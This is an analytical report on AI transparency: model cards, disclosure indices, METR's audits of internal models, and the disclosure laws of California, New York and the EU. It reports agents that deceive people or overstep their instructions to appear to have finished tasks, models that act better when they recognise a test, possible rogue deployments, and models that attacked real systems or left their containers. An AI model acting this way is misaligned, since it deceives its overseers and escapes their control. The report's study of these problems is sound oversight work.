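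xAI released Grok 4 that July with no account of its safety testing. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, both competitors of xAI, publicly called this irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. That answered the charge that xAI had done no testing, but it did not explain why the company had published no results. The card followed six weeks after the launch. xAI also published a card for its later model Grok 4.1, which Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, describe as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attacks and dual-use risks.

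Google and OpenAI have since published model cards more promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 3 Pro dated 18 November 2025 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro dated 19 February 2026, the days Google launched them. OpenAI published *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) for a modest update whose safety measures were largely the same as GPT-5's. It could have skipped that document by the reasoning it had used for GPT-4.1. In July 2026 it also published *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) for a pair of voice models. New laws that require some of this reporting may have encouraged the change. However, these examples come from only two companies, and cards published on time can still omit a lot.

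### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, giving one point for each item a company adequately disclosed. The items cover the resources used to build a company's flagship model, the model and its tests, and what happens once people use it. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

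The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in between. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one.

The average had been 58 in 2024. Some of the drop came from changes to the index, because the researchers revised many of the items and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computation and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Among the companies scored in both years, Google lost 6 points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, though the new items also affect these comparisons.

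A different study gives xAI one of the best scores. Mamirov and colleagues used software to search the web for documentation on 50 models, and three language models then voted on whether each topic was covered in detail, only mentioned, or absent. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each scored about 80%.

The two results differ partly because the studies measure different things. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the marks to safety tests and critical risks, and only 15% to training data. The Stanford-led index scores the disclosure of many specific facts about data, computing power and use, and a company can write at length about safety without disclosing any of them. The studies may also have assessed different xAI models, since the company was publishing more by the end of the year. Where the results conflict, the index deserves more weight because its team worked on it for a year and corresponded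 with the companies. Mamirov and colleagues' automated study cost less than $3 in total, and its paper says the framework has 23 subsections but lists 36.

### What the cards leave out

One card can contain results from several versions of a model. Anthropic states in its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that results come from the final checkpoints unless it specifies otherwise. For some tests on biological weapons, it used a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse harmful requests, because the ordinary model refused some of the questions. That version is right for estimating what the model could do for a determined attacker, but customers will never use it. Readers can tell such results apart only if the developer labels every exception, and Meta's launch of Llama 4 showed that they can't assume it will.

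Model cards don't list every test the developer ran, so readers can't tell when a result has been left out. If a well-known benchmark is missing, the developer may not have run it, or may have disliked the score. In April 2025, Google told Fortune that it had completed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" of Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the time, it had published no card with the results.

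Most published results, not only those in model cards, omit some test settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers essentially none. The data come from a shared database, so some of the missing settings may be in a footnote that nobody copied across.

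Reuel and colleagues also found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. A score that nobody has repeated is therefore less certain than its decimal places suggest. But this doesn't show that half of all unrepeated scores are off by that much, because contributors may be more likely to repeat a test whose result they doubt.

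Even a disclosed setting may show that a comparison means little. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists labs' CyScenarioBench scores side by side in a table, but states in a footnote that "each lab's scores are based on unique tasks".

Developers disclose even less about training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the company 3 points on the index's first 18 items, all of which concern training data. Anthropic earned them for naming the methods it uses to acquire data, identifying its web crawler, and telling users when it trains on their conversations. *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data, size, architecture and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

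Anthropic's description of its training data has also become vaguer. In its 2025 card for Claude 4, the company wrote that the model had trained on public web pages up to March 2025 and on data from users who had consented. The corresponding passage in the Mythos Preview card mentions public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but gives no date. A date is useful for judging contamination, because a model cannot have memorised questions written after its training data ended. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

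A card also covers only particular models, so readers cannot infer from it that the developer has nothing stronger. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as configurations of "our latest and most capable large language model". Eighteen days earlier, it had disclosed Model 2, which was stronger than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 may have been stronger than Model 2, or Anthropic may have been comparing Mythos 5.1 only with models it had released. In the second case, outsiders cannot infer from the statement how capable its unreleased models were.

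### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two proposals with similar names would fill some of these gaps. After reviewing 68 papers on how people report evaluations, Dhar and colleagues designed EvalCards, a short form that developers would complete for each model. Developers would give the details behind each score, list the languages and kinds of input they tested, and report safety tests and outside risk assessments, naming the assessor. In the researchers' trial form for Qwen3-4B-Base, the safety section was empty.

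They would also require a public procedure for disputing a claim. Developers would name the team responsible, publish deadlines for a reply, and correct the form or run more tests if the critic was right. This could have helped when Epoch AI tested o3, got a much lower score than OpenAI had, and published several possible reasons for the gap. Epoch AI could have used the procedure to ask OpenAI which reasons applied and expected an answer by a fixed date.

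Reuel and colleagues doubt that developers will fill in another form, since few have adopted earlier ones. Their Evaluation Cards instead collect results that are already public and flag what is missing. The system traces each score to the exact part of the benchmark and the scoring rule that produced it. For example, it traces a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" to accuracy on the advanced part of a set called MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. A reader who saw only the label might have assumed that the score covered all of MATH.

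The automatic approach has its own weakness. To gather a model's results, the software has to match different spellings of its name. The paper's example is "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", the second of which refers to a particular dated version. If the software merged names too freely, it could put a preview's score beside the released model's, as happened in public discussion of o3.

Neither proposal would reveal the tests a developer chose not to publish. Reuel and colleagues recommend that testers register their plans in advance, as medical researchers do with drug trials, but they leave registration to separate systems. A developer that registered 40 tests and reported 25 would have to explain the other 15. The proposed formats also wouldn't reveal stronger models in internal use, because both describe tests of models that somebody has chosen to write about.

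### Corrections after publication

Developers also revise published cards. Anthropic corrected its Mythos Preview card the day after it came out. It removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that actually came from Opus 4.6, and corrected its account of an outside group's findings on model welfare to match the latest version of that group's report.

The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed more changes. On 11 June, Anthropic changed chart labels in three sections from "Mythos" to "Fable". It also corrected the claim that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at maximum effort. The best result came at high effort, a lower setting. On 25 June, it corrected its description of how it had marked BenchCAD, a test that uses images. The original text described a marking change that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the tests. The scores stayed the same, but for 16 days anyone who tried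 to reproduce them from the card would have used the wrong method.

Anthropic also corrected a drafting error in a risk rating that day. The card's summary had put the risk from misalignment at "low", while the detailed section put it at "very low", so the company changed the summary to match. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment to "low" following the incidents it disclosed over the summer. Someone who compared that card with an uncorrected copy from June would find "low" in both summaries and miss the increase.

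The corrected card still has 9 June on its cover, so two people can cite the same title and date for different statements. But the list of changes at the front makes the differences easy to find. By contrast, Fortune had to compare archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra to find what OpenAI had changed.

### When a model recognises a test

An accurate card can still be misleading about behaviour if the model acts better when it recognises a test. Anthropic examined this in Mythos 5 with 200 simulated scenarios, favouring ones in which a model was likely to say that it might be in a test. Researchers suppressed a pattern in the model's internal activity that they associate with acting differently under observation. Mythos 5 then voiced such suspicions significantly less often and misbehaved significantly more, for example by accepting claims of authorisation that it could not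 verify, though the increase in misbehaviour was modest. Suppressing unrelated patterns, such as one derived from sentences about trains arriving and leaving, sometimes affected misbehaviour about as much, so some of the increase may come from disturbing the model at all. The card's figures therefore probably understate misbehaviour in real use, but the experiment cannot show by how much. Anthropic found the least awareness of being tested in scenarios that it had built from real programming sessions, which suggests that more realistic tests would help.

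### The case for withholding details

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, a model has to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the checks that DNA suppliers run. Publishing a good answer would help an attacker. Publishing test questions also makes them more likely to end up in models' training data.

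Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic has said that it keeps the sources, size and language mix of its training data private to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. It added that naming the sources of its licensed data would not necessarily make its development more responsible. Mamirov and colleagues also cite the effort involved, since a thorough card needs work from engineering, safety and communications teams that usually operate separately.

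These arguments justify some omissions much better than others. The danger of misuse is a reason to withhold the answers to a weapons test, but not the name of the checkpoint, the number of attempts or the date of the test. A list of data sources could save a competitor months of work, but the share of a benchmark's questions found in the training data would be of little use to it. Anthropic has already published checks for this overlap on SWE-bench without revealing what else was in its data.

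IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the index and stay in business, but IBM is not a very good precedent for the frontier developers because it sells mainly to other businesses and has less to lose if a competitor copies its methods. Comparing Anthropic and OpenAI is more useful because they compete directly. Wan and colleagues found only two items that OpenAI disclosed adequately and Anthropic did not, one on rewards for reporting flaws and one on keeping and deleting data. Anthropic earned points for every other item that OpenAI did, and for some that OpenAI did not. Competition alone is therefore a poor explanation for why OpenAI left those items out.

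If details really are dangerous or valuable, a developer can show them to an outside tester and let the tester publish a conclusion. This works only if the tester sees enough to form a judgement and is free to publish one the developer dislikes. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol only partly met the second condition, because OpenAI had the right to approve the report.

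## METR's test of internal models, and the laws that require reports on them

OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol under an arrangement for testing that one model before its launch. In a more ambitious project earlier in 2026, METR tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with their permission. None of the four companies had the right to approve the report on the industry that METR published in May.

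### METR's pilot at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its strongest model or models, including the raw text of their reasoning. It also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies decided which of their unpublished facts it could include.

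METR assessed companies instead of individual models, so it could repeat the exercise at intervals without waiting for a launch. A test tied to launches would miss unreleased models such as Anthropic's Model 2. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

The companies still had some influence over the report. They could redact or anonymise any unpublished fact about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says the report notes any effect the redactions had on its conclusions, but admits that they removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. The companies also received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

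A company could also leave the test without anyone outside knowing, if it did so before approving the use of its information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and then withdrew. xAI, for example, could be absent because METR never asked it, because it refused, or because it left.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, so it did not contest every redaction it might have, and it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies have given it access and tokens. One reader commented below the summary that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. That seems right, since any company could refuse to take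 part next time. This dependence makes the unflattering conclusions METR did publish more credible, but it also means that the absence of others is weaker evidence that there was nothing more to criticize.

### What METR found, and the missing comparison

METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the example of MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI. An agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks.

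The internal models did best on work where progress is easy to check, such as rewriting existing software, finding security flaws or making code run faster. They finished projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

METR assessed whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not keep it going against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken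 extreme steps to gain lasting power.

Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* used the findings to argue that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory. It also said the misbehaviour was happening inside the companies and "not in the products they make public". METR's evidence does not support such a sharp contrast, because some of it came from system cards and tests of public models.

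METR was unusually well placed to measure the gap between internal and public models because it could test both with the same methods. But neither its executive summary nor its progress report gives a figure for that gap, in points or in months. Both documents describe the agents at the four companies as a group. Separate figures would have encouraged readers to compare the companies, which METR was trying to avoid.

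The pilot is therefore good evidence that agents in internal use in early 2026 could finish some software projects lasting weeks. The summaries do not show how many of those projects the models available to paying customers at the time could have finished. The findings were also two months old when METR published them on 19 May. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which its staff had been using for most of the period METR studied.

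### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Eleven days before the pilot report, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had claimed there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it.

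Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey therefore couldn't distinguish employees who saw a 1% chance from those who saw a 45% chance.

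Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But following up on just the worrying answers can move the result in only one direction, and people may be less willing to give such an answer in conversation than on a form.

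METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. If AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only decided what to study, research would not be fully automated. But it could still speed up enormously, with much the same dangers as full automation.

METR still accepted the conclusion because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. In March, METR (2026) had made a similar point about the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its developer's work, saying that it would have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful public use. An unreleased model has no record of public use, so an outside reviewer would have much less other evidence to rely on if the same flawed survey were about Model 2.

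METR spent two months checking a claim about a model that was no longer Anthropic's best. The review did not apply to Mythos Preview, a better model that Anthropic's staff had been using widely for ten days when METR formally began work on 6 March, and for more than ten weeks when the review came out.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR was free to say publicly that the review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. In the pilot, by contrast, no company could block the final report, but any of them could have left unnoticed.

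### Days or weeks before a launch

Groups that test a model before its release usually have far less than two months. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen made spot checks and corrections, so individual entries may contain mistakes.

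| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

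The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. No test in the table lasted that long. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 working days, and AISI had three days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and decided not to give a formal assessment, because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long to develop.

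These periods may not be typical, since many developers don't disclose dates. Some earlier tests seem to have lasted longer. miclchen infers from the dates of the whole testing programme that outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o for roughly ten weeks before its launch in May 2024, though individual testers may have had less time.

Short tests are a particular problem if staff are already using the model for important work. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only its own 24-hour review before wide internal use, and outside testers joined later. By contrast, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, at about the time it first had the model. For most recent models, nobody outside the company knows when internal use began, so it's unclear whether outside testing came first. A test in the last week before a launch can still help customers, but it comes too late to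 warn anyone about the model's first weeks inside the company.

### What California, New York and the EU require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under this law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. Access that is mainly for testing does not count. The company must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model, so a model that only staff use does not need one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a system card with the required contents is enough.

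Under separate rules for internal use, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. (A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.) The framework must also explain how the developer reviews such risks when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only officials with a specific need may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

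New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The two laws have the same thresholds, but New York's covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). Companies will send their quarterly summaries to a new oversight office (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) within the state's Department of Financial Services (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

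It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only inside a company. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. But the Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and Recital 97, an explanatory passage, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that the Act would cover most models that companies actually use internally, because companies normally connect them to tools and to their own infrastructure. They add that important boundaries of this coverage remain untested.

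The Code of Practice, which sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the Act, requires them to send the European AI Office a detailed report on each model. Delaney and colleagues point out that the report must describe how the model has been used, including any part it played in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. But Kwon and Casper write that this report is due only when a company places the model on the market, and that for internal-only systems regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their interpretation of Recital 97, because if internal use can put a model on the market, the detailed report should be due then too. Developers with unreleased models have an interest in the narrower interpretation, under which internal use would not require the detailed report.

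| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Internal use of a frontier model by a large developer | The same, with a link to New York | Placing the model on the market, which may include some internal use |
| What the developer sends | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | The same | Detailed model report; otherwise mainly a general safety framework |
| When | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same | When it places the model on the market, with updates after material changes |
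| Who sees it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |

### What the public would still not learn

Model 2 shows how little of this reaches the public. Anthropic disclosed the model's scores in a risk report that its own policy calls for. SB 53 would not have required the company to publish anything about Model 2 in particular, because no third party could use the model. If the model was large enough for the law to cover it, the Office of Emergency Services should have received a summary of any risk assessment. But the law does not require that summary to include test scores or a comparison with public models.

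Kwon and Casper note that California and New York ask for summaries without the underlying data, and that neither state has an independent way to verify them. Users, researchers and journalists notice when a company describes a released model wrongly, but officials may not know that an internal model exists. California has no register of developers. New York will require large developers to register, so the state will learn which companies to watch but not which models they have.

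Neither state defines "extensive" internal use. A company might give a model to ten researchers, then to a hundred, then connect it to the code that trains its successor, without ever deciding when extensive use began. The model may also change in the meantime. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a model in January and then fine-tunes it daily through February. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company has nothing new to disclose if each change counts as minor under its own criteria.

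A quarterly schedule can also miss a whole period of internal use. Staff used Mythos Preview widely for 42 days before the announcement. If a company reports every 91 days, and internal use is equally likely to begin at any point in that cycle, the chance that a report falls due during those 42 days is:

42 ÷ 91 ≈ 46%

More often than not, the public would hear about such a model before the regulator received its next scheduled report. Delaney and colleagues propose tying reports to changes in risk instead. A company would write a new report within 14 days if a stronger internal model significantly undermined its existing argument that internal use was safe. For Mythos Preview, 14 days from the start of wide internal use would have ended on 10 March, four weeks before the announcement.

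California will publish some information from these reports. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly account of critical safety incidents, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature. Because the account will cover incidents and be anonymised and aggregated, it will not show how capable any developer's internal models are.

### A question Anthropic left unanswered

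In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sent the company questions on 10 August, and it replied two weeks later. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions.

He singled out one question that he said the company had not addressed at all. He had asked how often in the past year an internally deployed Anthropic model had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment where it is supposed to work. He also asked whether Anthropic had told the government, the public or anyone affected, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. He gave the company until 15 September to respond.

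In its April card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already mentioned a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. But that number covers one model and several kinds of incident, so nobody could use it to answer Casar's question.

SB 53 might not have produced the answer either. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and must say whether the incident involved internal use. But an escape that hurt nobody would normally count only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A company could therefore have many lesser escapes in a year without having to report any.

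Part of Casar's question was sensitive, because a list of the systems a compromised model could reach would be useful to an attacker. Anthropic could have given that list only to officials and published the number of past incidents, which would not help an attacker.

### What companies could disclose, and their objections

The laws let companies decide most of what goes into their reports, so Charnock and colleagues listed useful disclosures and picked four to start with. Companies would describe which worrying behaviours they watch for and how they would respond, what safeguards they have, what share of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, and broadly how far their internal models differ from their public ones. The last of these would supply the comparison missing from METR's summaries. Delaney and colleagues also suggest comparing internal models with public ones,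 because a risk that customers can already create is not specific to internal use.

Charnock and colleagues also list the objections they expect from developers. If a company revealed how much of its computing power went to internal models, competitors could learn about its strategy and might speed up their own automated research. Describing its safeguards could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, get around them. Demanding benchmarks are expensive to run well. Disclosing how much freedom internal models have could bring bad publicity or regulators' attention.

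Confidential or delayed disclosure would meet most of these objections, but not the one about publicity, because a company might respond to a reporting duty by looking less hard for problems. Anthropic could publish its few dozen incidents only because it had recorded them. A company that monitored its models less would have had fewer incidents to report and might have looked safer. As a partial remedy, Delaney and colleagues suggest making companies explain any kind of evidence they leave out. Readers could then tell whether a company had found nothing or had not looked.

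The worry about a race applies even to a broad statement about capability, since learning that a competitor has a better model in-house may make a company hurry. Anthropic apparently found this risk acceptable when it disclosed Model 2.

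## How far ahead internal models are: the competing estimates

The disclosure laws do not require companies to say how much better their internal models are than the ones they sell, so outsiders estimate the gap from the companies' incentives, remarks by staff, and the few figures the companies choose to publish. Some expect competition to keep the gap small, others believe it is large and growing, and others suspect that companies exaggerate it.

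The estimates disagree partly because "ahead" can mean different things. A developer is ahead in ability if its internal model does better work than any public one, and ahead in time by however long the public must wait for an equally good model. It is ahead only in access if its staff can use a new model that customers cannot, but that model is hardly better than the old one.

### Why competition might keep the gap small

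*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes an anonymous startup founder who thinks people overrate the chance of companies keeping their best models secret. The founder argues that holding a model back is expensive because AI companies need to raise another $20 billion or so every year, and to do that they have to show investors growing revenue. Financial pressure came up in 10 of the study's 25 interviews.

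The autumn of 2026 fits this argument well. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then beat it on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on the Artificial Analysis index at a lower launch price, according to Mynavi News. OpenAI responded with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after the first Astra, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that there was "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with" (quoted by thezvi). The three companies' best public models then scored 65, 62 and 60 on the index. With competitors that close, a company holding back a much better model would be giving up an easy first place.

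Two statements from OpenAI at that launch also suggest a small gap, though neither gives its size. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that $20 a month now buys a model that surpasses the best human intelligence in some domains. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that many employees use the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as their default model for technical and other work. If they had something far better for everyday work, they would presumably use it. But Brown was comparing the product with people, not with OpenAI's unreleased models, and employees may choose Sol because it is fast.

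The main weakness of this view is that a company only has to beat the models its competitors sell, which it may be able to do with its second-best model. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their strongest models in-house, none of them loses customers to the others. A PhD student in the study by Field and colleagues expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and use it to teach the cheaper models that they sell. Public rankings could then stay close while the companies' internal models moved further ahead of the ones they release.

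### Why the gap might be large

Delaney and Acharya, writing for AI Frontiers in August 2025, asked why a company would give competitors tools that could speed up its own research. One of their examples was Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that is trained on Google's private data and available only to its engineers. They expected companies to have more reason to keep models in-house as AI got better at technical work, and thought some important systems might never be released. They forecast that the gap "could widen" but did not estimate its size.

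Computing costs may have the same effect. A former scientist at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1,000,000 in salaries. If so, a company would have to charge customers ten times its computing cost to earn as much from selling that computing power. This cannot be true for all of a company's computers, because they have to be paid for, but it could be true for the most expensive models. Selling a model also lets competitors train their own models on its answers. Participants raised the fear of helping competitors in 12 interviews, limited computing power in 10, and security or imitation in six.

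Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, suggests that a developer could keep its lead even after a public release if each unreleased model helps it build the next one before competitors catch up with the last. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the methods spread to other companies.

Mills's report for Axios, published on 24 November 2026, makes the most direct claim that the gap is already large. It draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to them, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's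 spokesperson said it might hold models back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

With that many sources, one unhappy employee is unlikely to have invented the story. But the article does not specify how many of them vouched for the models' power, how many had used the models, or what "far more powerful" means in scores or months. The article is good evidence that people close to the companies believe the gap is large, but weak evidence of its size.

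### Who gains from a hidden model

An unreleased model is very good advertising because it can impress investors and recruits, and no customer can complain about it. Staff who own shares benefit too. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* makes a mild version of this charge against OpenAI, which published figures on its pretraining progress in November 2026. It suggests that, besides its stated concern for safety, the company may have wanted to stay in the news and become the standard others measure themselves against.

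Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI trends, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's published curve is an artefact of how the company measured it, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI used little test data.

This kind of doubt has precedent, since early claims about Mythos Preview's research contributions proved overstated when Anthropic checked them. But Anthropic also passed up a chance to exaggerate when it called Model 2 only "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, and the Riemann proof passed Lean's checks, which publicity can't influence. Some of Mills's sources accuse their own executives of putting profit before safety, which makes it less likely that they are promoting their employers, although warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also make it look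 impressive.

Anthropic's stock-market listing gives it shareholders to impress, but they can also sue it over misleading statements. thezvi points out that Anthropic was in a legally required quiet period until 14 December, and that lawyers could challenge every choice behind a number it published. The law may therefore discourage accurate disclosures as well as inflated ones.

The sceptics give good reason to discount phrases such as "far more powerful" when no test accompanies them, but their argument is much weaker against results that outsiders have checked.

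### What 25 researchers expected

In interviews in August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully accelerate AI research. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company. Several participants thought the government might step in, and one predicted that the FBI would raid a company that kept such a model to itself.

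The study's abstract reports that more participants, 17 of the 25, expect companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. This is a weaker prediction, because a company can reserve more than before and still sell most of what it makes. For the first set of figures, the researchers had Claude read the transcripts and categorise the participants, so some borderline cases may depend on its judgement.

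These answers cannot measure the gap, because the participants were predicting how companies would treat models that did not yet exist, and the interviewers did not test any models. Only seven of the 25 participants worked at a frontier company at the time, and four more had left one. The interviewers had invited 182 people, found through personal recommendations and through papers and workshops on subjects such as self-improving AI, so the sample probably favours people who take that idea seriously. A random sample of 20 people that split evenly would still give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 70%.

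About 14 months later, OpenAI released a research-capable model, as the minority had predicted, but kept back the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. The released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is the first public model that the company rates "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

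### Three versions of Astra in one autumn

On 5 September 2026, two days after the first Astra's release, OpenAI's Codex lead, Thibault Sottiaux, wrote that the model had probably been the company's "biggest competitive advantage" before it became generally available (quoted by Liberty). He said OpenAI had brought some of its plans forward by six months because productivity had risen so much.

The six months in Sottiaux's statement refer to OpenAI's plans for other launches, not to Astra's lead over public models. OpenAI moved those launches from the middle of 2027 to its developer conference on 29 September. Those dates are about nine months apart, so even the six months is imprecise. The statement does establish that OpenAI had access to Astra before the public did. It had this access for at least 33 days before the release, because it published mathematical results from an internal Astra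 on 1 August. Astra must also have been better than the public models in some way to be an advantage, but Sottiaux gave no measurement, and he was promoting a new product.

Staff use of AI does not measure the lead either. In mid-August, while Astra was still internal, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day, according to Liberty. That figure had roughly quadrupled by October, even though Astra was on sale by then.

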